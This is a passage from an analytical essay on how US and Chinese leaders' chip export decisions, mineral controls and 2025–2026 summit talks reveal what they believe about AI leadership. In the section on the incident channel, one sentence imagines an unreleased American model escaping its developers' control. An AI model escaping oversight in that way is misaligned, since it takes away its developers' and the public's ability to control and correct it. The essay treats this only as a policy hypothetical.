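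A leader who held the strong claim would be very unlikely to approve sales on this scale. Suppose, for illustration, that 15% of presidents who held it would allow them, compared with 50% of those who didn't. If we start from a 30% chance that Trump holds the strong claim, the approvals lower it to about 11%. That is a much larger change than his small AI budgets justify.

Revenue is a weak explanation for the decision. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, all the approved chips would have sold for about $26 billion and brought the government $6.6 billion, or roughly 0.1% of a year's federal revenue. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects its share indirectly, through a 25% tariff charged when the chips enter the United States for inspection before going on to China. Two senior Democrats, Ron Wyden and Richard Neal, call this an unconstitutional export tax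 in disguise. Trump likes deals in which the government visibly gets a share, and that may have made the sales easier to defend. But someone who thought the chips could lead to America losing its independence would not approve the sales for this amount of money.

### Can selling chips preserve a lead?

The most serious defence of selling American chips to China is that it helps the United States stay ahead. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, largely persuaded Trump and Lutnick of this. Huang argued that if Chinese developers can buy decent American chips, China has less reason to develop its own and stays dependent on the United States.

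The argument for selling chips to China, like David Sacks's market-share definition of winning, relies on developers staying with the chips they know. Huawei would get fewer customers and less practice, and Washington could later threaten to cut off supplies, a threat that wouldn't work against a country that makes its own chips. The argument is reasonable for someone who holds the middle claim and expects the competition to last decades.

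The argument for making China dependent on American chips fits poorly with the strong claim. Huawei might take ten years to lose its market, but Tencent could train a model on H200s within months of receiving them. If AGI were three years away, the extra compute would matter far more than Chinese programmers' reliance on American technology. The argument also assumes that Beijing would let its industry become dependent, and Lutnick's remark about addiction made Beijing less likely to allow it. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese leaders had found his comments insulting, and that regulators then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

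Lutnick may believe the argument, but other motives could explain his support for sales equally well. Critics in CBS News' *Lutnick should have prevented the diversion of sensitive Nvidia AI chips* (2026) ask whether his friendship with Huang and ties to Chinese companies affected his oversight of the chip trade. Lutnick's warnings to colleagues in 2026 were about trade.

### The Nvidia scandal and the cabinet dispute

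In 2026 the main argument in Washington moved from licensed sales to chips that Chinese companies could obtain or use without a licence. On 31 May BIS issued guidance confirming that the 2023 licence requirement still applied to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the decision to abandon the AI Diffusion Rule had left this unclear. Quartz (2026) notes that the uncertainty mattered in countries such as Malaysia, where Chinese firms might have acquired Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips without a licence.

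A larger dispute concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres on advanced Nvidia chips and sells the computing power to Chinese firms, among others. Catalini and Rugaber's *Nvidia Scandal Sparks Trump Cabinet Split* cites press reports that Megaspeed has bought more than $4 billion worth of the chips. American officials suspected the company of sending chips into China illegally, which it denies. In May 2026 Trump and several officials received a classified memo about Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence reportedly suspects of being a Chinese agent. China denies the spying allegation.

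Curi and Caputo's sources say that Trump approved action against suspected diversion of chips in May, in August and on 5 November, and that Lutnick's department failed to carry it out each time. At the November meeting in the Oval Office, Bessent, Marco Rubio, Pete Hegseth and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, argued for the controls, while Lutnick warned that they would "start a trade war with China". Trump called Elon Musk, who also supported them, and then said "Let's get it done." *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that Bessent had asked Lutnick earlier that day why Megaspeed was not on the Entity List, the government's export blacklist. The Commerce Department says that no such conversation took place.

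The dispute became public after news of Huang's affair with Alice Huang. He resigned on 12 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC he was "frustrated" with the delay, and that the Treasury, State and Defense departments had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*). He also said Trump had made it very clear that China should get no Nvidia chips "above H100s". But Trump himself had announced the sale of the H200, which is more advanced than the H100.

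Bessent's position is hard to read as a belief about AGI. In 2025 he described the H20 as something to bargain with, and on 20 November 2026 he said that sales of older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions. He wanted the government to stop a suspected smuggler with suspected links to Chinese intelligence, but even someone who held only the weak claim would want that. He and Lutnick had also been rivals since both wanted to be treasury secretary.

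Trump's conduct is more informative. He could have overruled Lutnick at any time, and after the Oval Office meeting his administration needed only ten days to announce a major new rule. Yet he let six months pass after first approving action in May. He later said that Lutnick "might have delayed" the listing to avoid a blow-up with China, according to Semblen's *Lutnick to testify publicly on Nvidia chip exports*, which collects press coverage. If Trump had thought that compute would soon decide who led the world, he would have checked that his order had been carried out. But he may have wanted the controls and been let down by his subordinates, or Lutnick may have talked him out of them in private, as some of Caputo and Curi's sources believe.

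On 23 November Nvidia's board reinstated Huang, with Trump's approval. The next day the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, six related entities and Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. These were its first additions to the list in more than a year. Alibaba called the decision "erroneous" and promised to "seek all legal avenues" (Liang, 2026, *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the listing might add little, because the department had left out a key part of the usual rule. Lutnick has agreed to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December.

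### The rule on overseas data centres

The November rule closed a gap much older than the chip controls. BIS decided in 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could therefore legally use them remotely in a data centre in Singapore or Malaysia. Both Biden and Trump left this gap open for years after October 2022.

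Accounts of the rule give different starting dates because the government released it in stages. BIS announced it on 15 November 2026 and filed it for public inspection on 16 November. The rule took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register published it. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. By Nvidia's published figures, about 760 H200s would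 reach it. The limit applies across linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading the chips over several buildings. Exporters also need licences to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

This limit is strict because 760 chips are far too few to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. A leader who held the weak claim would probably not have imposed it on every Chinese company and risked sales in five friendly countries. The rule also took effect in the week of the Shenzhen summit, though a president who cared only about trade would have preferred to wait.

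But the timing suggests that political pressure was also a motive. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the Huang scandal. Congress and the press were asking why Chinese companies could use chips that they weren't allowed to buy, and doing nothing had become politically damaging. In its announcement, BIS (2026) unusually described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. That looks more like a record of who had won the cabinet dispute than a statement about AI. The stated aims were to promote American technology worldwide and to stop rivals from evading existing limits. BIS also called the hardware "super intelligence (SI) chips", but only because Trump had renamed AI in September.

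The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on exporting model weights. A government that expected the first superintelligence to settle the contest would care even more about the finished model than about the chips, because a rival who copied the weights would not need to train one. Repealing the weight controls therefore fits the middle claim better than the strong one, although the controls had never been enforced and companies have their own reasons to guard their models. Five days after the announcement, Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", which also fits the middle claim better.

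### China's reluctance to buy

China's leaders have been less eager to buy American chips than many people in Washington expected. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the United States agreed to resume sales of Nvidia's H20 chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chips contained "backdoors" that would let outsiders track or disable them. Nvidia denied this. The Financial Times reported that in September the regulator told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. According to Reuters, Beijing then required new state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips, and those in early construction to remove foreign ones.

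China's response to the H200 was less consistent. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs officers had orders not to let the chips in. Two weeks later, it reported that Beijing had cleared several large companies to buy some. Nvidia's "limited shipments" could therefore reflect Chinese reluctance, American conditions or both.

These restrictions denied China a lot of computing power. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official who oversees export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Other estimates were higher, but by May 2026 Washington had approved the sale of more than four times Kessler's figure in H200s and similar chips, most of them more powerful than Huawei's. If Xi Jinping believed that AGI was a few years away and that the first country to build it would stay ahead permanently, he had a strong reason to buy all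 the approved chips and worry about Huawei later.

Self-reliance explains the policy better. A domestic chip industry needs customers, and companies that can buy from Nvidia tend not to buy from Huawei, because its software is weaker. Xi had told the Politburo in April 2025 that China must master high-end chips, and the state was already paying for new chip factories through the Big Fund. A leader who holds the middle claim would accept a few years of slower progress in exchange for an industry that no foreign government can shut down. A leader who holds only the weak claim would accept the same trade after seeing Washington ban the H20 in April and offer it again in July.

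A believer in the strong claim could defend Beijing's policy of discouraging chip imports in two ways. First, American chips might contain hidden controls, or Washington might cut off supplies just before the decisive moment. These risks are a good reason not to depend entirely on Nvidia, but a weak reason to refuse chips that could be useful in the meantime. Second, Chinese companies could still rent the best American chips abroad, so refusing inferior ones at home set them back less than it seems. Beijing appears to have tolerated such renting, which gave Chinese developers compute while reserving much of the home market for Chinese chipmakers. The November rule makes such renting much harder. If Beijing continues to discourage imports after February 2027, the policy will be stronger evidence against the strong claim than it was in 2025.

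The purchases that Beijing did allow are also evidence, because leaders who thought AI was just another industry would have had less reason to make exceptions for the companies that build China's best models. Buying some chips while protecting Huawei is roughly what the middle claim predicts.

### Minerals as a bargaining tool

China also controls exports of minerals that chipmakers, carmakers and arms manufacturers need. In August 2023 it began requiring licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in semiconductors. On 3 December 2024, the day after the Biden administration issued new chip rules, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It restricted seven rare-earth elements in April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs.

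China announced its broadest measures on 9 October 2025, when it claimed the right to license foreign-made goods containing even small amounts of its rare earths. It also said it would review applications case by case when the materials were for advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. The review rule targeted the same technologies as the American controls, and shows that Chinese officials thought they could hurt the United States through AI chips.

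However, Beijing was retaliating. Ten days earlier, BIS had issued its Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm they owned at least half of. The two governments soon reached a truce. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) explains that China suspended the October controls and promised general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite. In return, the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule until 9 November 2026.

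A leader who held any of the three claims might use minerals in this way, so the restrictions themselves are almost no evidence of what China's leaders believe about AI. China's requests in return are better evidence. Rare earths were probably its best leverage over the United States, and it used them to obtain relief for thousands of firms in many industries. A leader who expected AGI to decide the contest would have pressed above all for compute. China may have done so in private, but the one specific request that became public was about making its own chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Beijing wanted Washington to ease its limits on high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei needs for its AI processors. More memory would help China build a chip industry over many years, but buying Nvidia's chips would produce a better model sooner.

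## What US and Chinese leaders have told each other about AI

The disputes over chips and minerals concerned trade in things AI needs, but since 2023 the American and Chinese presidents have also discussed AI itself. The issues a leader raises with a rival can be better evidence of what the leader believes than a speech at home, because summits are short and each request uses up goodwill that could have gone towards another. What a leader refuses to give up is even better evidence. But outsiders mostly see only readouts, the summaries each government publishes after a meeting, and each government chooses what to leave out.

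### The Biden–Xi talks

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments would hold talks on AI. Officials met once under Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. The foreign ministry's head of North American affairs led the Chinese side, which suggests that Beijing saw the talks more as part of its relations with Washington than as a technical discussion.

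In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a small concession by China, which had long resisted talking about its nuclear arsenal. But the United States had already adopted the policy in 2022, and probably no leader would want to hand that decision to AI. A president who believed any of the three claims about AI leadership could have agreed to the statement.

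### Beijing, May 2026

When Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials told Chow that such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. A government that thought AI was strategically decisive would also want that information, so the agreement to talk doesn't show that either leader doubts AI's importance.

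AI was not the main business of the visit. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, concluded that both sides prioritized keeping the 2025 economic truce. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) describes Beijing's aims as extending the truce, heading off new tariffs and export controls, and getting Washington to restrain Taiwan. Export controls affect chips, but avoiding new ones was only one of these aims.

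The two governments' accounts of the visit differed a good deal. Fox News (2026) reported that the White House left Taiwan out of its readout, while the Chinese government made Taiwan the centre of its own. The White House also announced that the leaders had confirmed a shared goal of removing North Korea's nuclear weapons. Chinese statements did not affirm this, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026). The leaders may therefore have discussed AI even if a readout omits it, and they may not have reached an agreement that only one government reports.

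### The September agreement

Officials discussed AI again on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington, as part of consultations on trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used the meetings to work on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Bessent was already handling the trade talks, so the choice of a finance minister to negotiate AI safety is weak evidence of how either government ranks AI.

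At the White House on 24 September, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control and Trump resisted new curbs, as The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is more informative than most of his remarks about winning, because he gave it as a reason for refusing something while hosting Xi. It implies he thought the American lead was valuable and the US could lose it, which fits the middle claim. It would also fit the strong claim if he thought superintelligence was close, but he didn't say so.

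The two leaders still agreed on the incident channel and on regular talks, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs but that analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese government doesn't seem to have adopted the term. The State Council's own summary, published a day later, still used "AI", and China's foreign ministry had said only that it respected Trump's choice. Xi probably just agreed not to object. Even if he had adopted the term, that wouldn't show what he expects from AI, because Trump uses it for all AI.

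### The incident channel

Under the September agreement, either government could quickly warn the other about a serious incident involving its AI models. Bessent described the plans in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two countries would keep competing but must reduce the risks and avoid misunderstandings. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

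Berkowitz notes that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that about two weeks before the deadline for the next talks, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

The existence of the AI channel doesn't show whether Washington and Beijing think AI is strategically decisive. Some people have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone", the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how dangerous slow messages could be. Both governments thought nuclear weapons could decide a war and went on building them, so having a hotline is compatible with believing that a technology is decisive. But after the Chernobyl accident of 1986,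 governments also agreed to warn each other about accidents at nuclear power stations, and nobody thought that leading in nuclear power would bring world domination.

If either government reported a serious AI incident to the other, that would be better evidence of what its leaders believe, because the report would reveal something about what its best models can do and how they fail. If an unreleased American model escaped its developers' control, a president who expected that model's successor to decide the contest with China would be very reluctant to tell Beijing within hours, unless he feared that China would otherwise mistake the incident for an attack.

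In September both governments announced that the "next" exchange would take place in or by November, so they seem to count the talks before the Washington summit as the dialogue's first meeting. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) also calls those talks the countries' first AI dialogue, although officials had met in Geneva two years earlier. The next session was still due on 17 November. Trump and Xi discussed AI two days later, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session by early December. A missed deadline would suggest that AI safety is not urgent for either leader, but a short delay could have many causes.

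### Shenzhen and the "minimum guardrails"

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Better-sourced accounts support only a much weaker claim. In the Reuters story carried by The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Trump says only that he and Xi agreed it was good to have guardrails, not that they agreed on any specific ones.

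Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But "involved" is vague enough that an army could keep this promise and still automate most of its work, for example by having an officer spend ten seconds approving a list of targets drawn up by AI.

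The Chinese foreign ministry's account described no specific safety mechanism, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) points out. The state news agency Xinhua's report, which Guangming Online carried as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), didn't describe one either. The table compares what each side has reported. The September wording comes from the White House and the State Council, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

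| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks (September) | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose of the talks (September) | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange (September) | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel (September) | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
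| Guardrails (November) | Trump says both leaders agreed that having them was good | Xi calls for coordination against AI's security risks; no agreement on guardrails |
| Human control (November) | Bessent says both leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions using AI | Xi wants AI always to remain under human control; no agreement on military use |
| Cooperation (November) | Bessent expected the summit to advance the SI dialogue | Trump calls for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence" |

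In September the two governments described their agreement in almost the same words, apart from the name of the technology, so they had evidently negotiated the text. In November their descriptions differed, and the American one was more ambitious. It resembles the May announcement about North Korea, which Beijing never confirmed. The Shenzhen agreement on guardrails is therefore best regarded as reported by Trump and Bessent but not yet confirmed by China, although it is close to what Xi asked for.

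Xinhua's report is also a Chinese summary of what Trump said, so its emphasis may differ from his. Still, it attributes the term "super intelligence" to Trump and "artificial intelligence" to Xi, which is further evidence that Xi did not adopt the new term.

### Does AI rank below trade and Taiwan?

On its own, Xinhua's November report makes AI look like a minor subject. Xi mentions trade, drugs, illegal migration and online fraud before AI, which gets one sentence. He then turns to Taiwan, the only subject on which he warns of consequences, and tells the United States to "keep doing the right thing" and avoid major setbacks in relations. Trump mentions super intelligence last in a list that begins with farm products.

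The main commitments in the declaration that Trump and Xi signed with Vladimir Putin the same day did not concern AI either, although Putin had told schoolchildren nine years earlier that the leader in AI would rule the world. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists those commitments as reform of the United Nations, more refined fuel, immunity for officials in international courts, and a reaffirmation that nobody should fight a nuclear war.

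But leaders don't always spend the most time on what matters most to them. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, says that farm trade is fairly easy to make progress on compared with AI and chip controls, and that both sides might want to start with something easy to build trust. Similarly, the declaration contains no plan to negotiate a treaty reducing nuclear arsenals, but this doesn't mean the three leaders consider nuclear weapons unimportant. Trump has long wanted such a treaty among all three countries, but China refuses because its arsenal is much smaller.

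What the leaders asked of each other is better evidence of their beliefs than how often AI came up. If Xi held the strong claim, he would have had good reason for alarm by November, when the best American models were pulling further ahead of the best Chinese ones. He would want either much more compute for China or a limit on what American laboratories could build, and he would offer a great deal in return. He might soften his demands on Taiwan or guarantee supplies of rare earths for years. The public accounts include no such request or offer. In them, Xi asks for communication and coordination on AI safety, and focuses his pressure on the issue of Taiwan.

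Xi may have asked for more in private. He may also have thought a limit on American labs would be worthless because China couldn't verify compliance. And asking for compute would have shown Trump how well the export controls were working. For these reasons, the three summits are only moderate evidence that Xi does not expect the first country with AGI to win permanently. They are much weaker evidence against the middle claim, since a leader who thinks in decades could still choose to deal with soybeans first.

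Trump's choices are harder to interpret. The new rule on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres took effect on the day he met Xi, so he was willing to risk some friction. He may have wanted to protect the American lead in compute or to quiet his critics at home. Xi still welcomed him warmly, and the friction did him little harm.

### Global rules and human control

Trump had told the United Nations in September that he would reject any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He repeated the message to the APEC leaders in Shenzhen a few hours before he and Xi agreed that guardrails were good. He said AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that people had to manage very carefully. He called it the biggest technological change since the Industrial Revolution, having told the United Nations that it was bigger than the Industrial Revolution.

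Reports differ on whether Trump opposed "robust" or "globalist" regulation of AI at the APEC summit. In Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on notes by the White House press pool, he opposes "any form of robust regulation". In the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) ("Trump opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI at the APEC summit in China"), he opposes "globalist" regulation. The two words sound similar enough that somebody may have misheard. "Globalist" seems more likely, because it matches his speech at the United Nations and is easier to reconcile with his agreement with Xi later that day. If so, he was objecting to rules made by other countries, not to every kind of safeguard.

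A president who thought his country was about to win permanently would reject global rules, but Trump might reject them without believing that, because he opposes international regulation in general. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of presidents who believe the strong claim would reject such rules, as would 75% of presidents who share Trump's general politics but don't believe it. If the probability that Trump believes the strong claim was 30% before his speech, the speech would raise it only to about 34%.

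A president who thought that superintelligence would be decisive, and whose country was ahead by most of a year, might even try to negotiate a treaty that stopped China where it was. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, with the United States as one of its main sponsors, did something similar. It let the countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them, while most others promised never to build any. China would probably refuse such a treaty on AI, but Trump has shown no interest in trying. He talks about AI rules mainly as a burden on American companies, which fits a belief that AI is an enormously valuable industry better than a belief that it is a weapon no rival could match.

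Xi's call for human control is just as easy to explain without the strong claim. He would have said much the same whether he expected superintelligence in 2028 or never. China is behind in AI, so any safeguard that slowed the most advanced developers would slow American ones more. Supporting human control also commits China to very little, since its government already insists on controlling what AI systems may tell the public.

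Xi's message to the other APEC leaders fits his domestic policies better than it fits the idea of a race. He called the digital economy and AI "the engines of innovation-driven growth", and urged governments to use AI to upgrade their industries and to let data move more freely across borders. He also offered $20 million to support APEC cooperation. The speech is consistent with wanting to win by spreading AI through the economy, and to sell Chinese technology to neighbouring countries.

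Once he was home, Trump again spoke of winning. On 4 December he told reporters that the microchip was the most powerful weapon in the world and that whoever first achieved superiority in AI would win the technological race, according to the Russian news site Life.ru. If the report is accurate, this is one of his clearest statements that being first matters, but saying it to reporters committed him to nothing. Two weeks earlier, by Xinhua's account, he had proposed to Xi in person that they work together on the same technology. The two remarks are easier to reconcile if he thinks of AI as a market in which America is ahead than if he thinks of it as a weapon. The next chance to compare his public statements with his private requests will probably be the G20 summit in Miami later in December, where Ng expects him to meet Xi for the fourth time this year.

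## Insiders' accounts and the political uses of race language

Former officials can describe arguments that never appeared in speeches or official summaries of summits. Since early 2025, several advisers to Joe Biden and Donald Trump have given long interviews about how their administrations viewed AI. Most of them have an interest in defending their record, and some have since worked for AI companies. Talk of a race with China also calls for caution, because companies and officials have often used it to get things they already wanted.

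### Biden's advisers and AGI

Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, worked in the White House for all four years of Biden's term, so he was well placed to know what its AI staff expected. In a March 2025 interview with Ezra Klein, *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, he said "we were building a foundation for something that was coming" and that Trump's team would have to deal with it.

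Officials probably knew less than the interview's title implies. Gary Marcus, in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, objected that Klein was too certain AGI was imminent, but agreed that it will matter a lot when it comes. Dean Ball, who worked on AI in Trump's White House, said after leaving that he knew little more than his interviewer about what happens inside the leading laboratories (*Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, The Cognitive Revolution). Officials' forecasts of AGI therefore seem to rest largely on public evidence and on what the companies tell them.

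Buchanan was more guarded in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025. He said the chip controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies", since the same chips are useful for work on nuclear weapons and codes. He said he would never advise a country to "bank its entire future on superintelligence", but he wouldn't advise it to give up its lead in AI either.

Buchanan went on to reject the strong claim fairly directly. He divides the competition with China into building the best models, spreading them around the world, and using them for national security. He thinks the United States could win the first and still fall behind. His example is the tank, which Britain and France developed during the First World War but Germany used far better at the start of the Second. In his view, a lead in computing power only gives a country time, and a country that wastes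 it gets "zero points".

Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he advises Anthropic, which favours strict chip controls and would benefit if the government used more AI. But in 2020, before he joined the White House and before Anthropic existed, he had already argued in Foreign Affairs that computing power was important, so his current work is a poor explanation for that part of his view.

### Acting on a possibility

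Chris McGuire, who spent almost three years on Biden's National Security Council, remembers less agreement about AI's future. In a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, he says that some colleagues were completely convinced that AI would keep improving as developers used more computing power. He considered it "a strong possibility, but not at all a guarantee". All of them still supported the chip controls because they thought the policy would be worthwhile either way.

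This makes the controls harder to interpret. Suppose a president expects them to do the country 1 unit of harm, and to bring 10 units of benefit if AI turns out to be decisive but none otherwise. They are worth imposing if the chance that AI will be decisive is above 10%, so a president who is 90% sure and one who is 15% sure would both impose them. If the controls also bring 2 units of benefit by slowing China's weapons research, they are worth imposing even if the chance is zero.

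McGuire and Buchanan both have a reason to tell the story this way, because a policy that works without AGI is easier to defend if AGI arrives late. Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives AGI a larger role, reporting that the controls came partly from a belief that the first country to achieve AGI would gain irreversible dominance. It adds that Jason Matheny, one of the people behind the policy, had researched existential risk at Oxford. His background makes it likely that he knew the argument for the strong claim, but not that he or Biden accepted it.

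The two accounts may describe different years. Transformer reports that key members of the administration became more concerned about AGI after the release of ChatGPT, which came a month after the first controls. Concern about AGI could therefore explain later controls, such as the AI Diffusion Rule, better than it explains the first ones.

The policy also began with a small group. Buchanan names four colleagues who shared his conviction in 2021, and says that Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, gave them "a lot of rope" while most of the government was busy with Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine. Buchanan says Biden backed them, but a president can back his staff on a technical question without having a theory about it. These accounts therefore offer little evidence of what Biden himself believed.

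### Sullivan's planning assumption

Sullivan was closer to Biden than either of them. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, recorded about a week after Trump's AI Action Plan came out in July 2025, the host asked how convinced he was about AGI. Sullivan said governments should treat transformative AI within a couple of years as "a distinct possibility" and plan for it. But because very capable people disagreed, he didn't think it was certain to arrive by 2027, 2028 or even 2030.

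He had read *AI 2027*, a scenario JD Vance also read, and had phoned people to ask how accurate it was. Some technologists told him it was entirely credible, while others had doubts. He also admitted to having trouble grasping ideas such as recursive self-improvement, the mechanism behind the strong claim. These answers are fairly good evidence of sincerity, because someone who only wanted to sell a policy would have little reason to volunteer his own doubts and confusion.

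When asked what was threatening about China, Sullivan gave examples that had little to do with superintelligence: cheap subsidised exports, malware that Chinese hackers had planted in American infrastructure, and China's military build-up. He also recalled that China had pressured the National Basketball Association in 2019 after a team's general manager supported protesters in Hong Kong. If the whole world ran on Chinese AI, he argued, Beijing could penalise speech everywhere. This fear of long-term dependence fits the middle claim.

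According to The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, a January 2026 interview, Sullivan held a planning exercise in the Situation Room in 2022 on how an AI arms race with China might develop. The scenarios ranged from trade wars to real wars and perhaps the arrival of AGI. The results are classified. The exercise shows only that senior officials thought AGI was worth some planning time, since governments rehearse many disasters they consider unlikely. None of the scenarios included a future president loosening the chip controls, an omission Sullivan called a possible "failure of imagination".

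Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), the article based on Sullivan's call three days before he left office, reports that in every background conversation, where officials speak on condition of not being named, Biden's senior staff came back to beating China in AI. It adds, "Nothing else matters, they basically said." If that is accurate, the officials were blunter in private than in public. We would expect the opposite if they had invented the race for voters.

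But the word "basically" shows that this is the reporters' summary, and officials who brief reporters expect to influence the story. Transformer repeats the line, so it isn't separate confirmation. The same Axios article predicts that "there won't be one winner in this AI race", because rivals would soon match any large advance through research, hacking or spying. The reporters evidently thought the race could be intense even if no lead would last.

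### Dean Ball and Trump's White House

Fewer people have left Trump's second administration and talked about its views on AI. The most useful account is Ball's. He spent four months at the White House science office in 2025 and drafted much of the AI Action Plan. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that the chance of superintelligence within 20 years was 80% or 90%, and that it would probably come in five to ten. He doubted that it would transform the world overnight, since companies and armies take years to replace their equipment. He thought connecting the American military's systems to one another could take 15 or 20 years, even if the attempt succeeded.

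Ball thought superintelligence was quite near, yet he helped write a plan that never mentions it. The omission is therefore weaker evidence of what the drafters believed than it seems. His doubts about sudden change may also explain why the plan focuses on near-term steps.

Ball's account is better evidence about the plan than about what Trump believes. He told The Cognitive Revolution that a White House staff member's job is to carry out the president's vision, and that staff who think they know better don't get far. He called Trump perhaps "the most dovish president on China" that America would have for some time, and more willing than Biden to make a deal. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Trump thinks a deal could lead to the US losing its independence, but Ball was describing Trump's policy and did not report a private conversation about AGI.

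His standing is now disputed. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported in June that he would lead a new team there on frontier AI policy. According to SmarterX, White House officials then told the New York Post that he had exaggerated his part in the plan and had been a junior or mid-level analyst whose ideas they often ignored. The officials were warning OpenAI about hiring him at the time, which gave them a motive to play down his role. Ball gave both interviews well before he joined OpenAI, so the job probably doesn't explain what he said in them.

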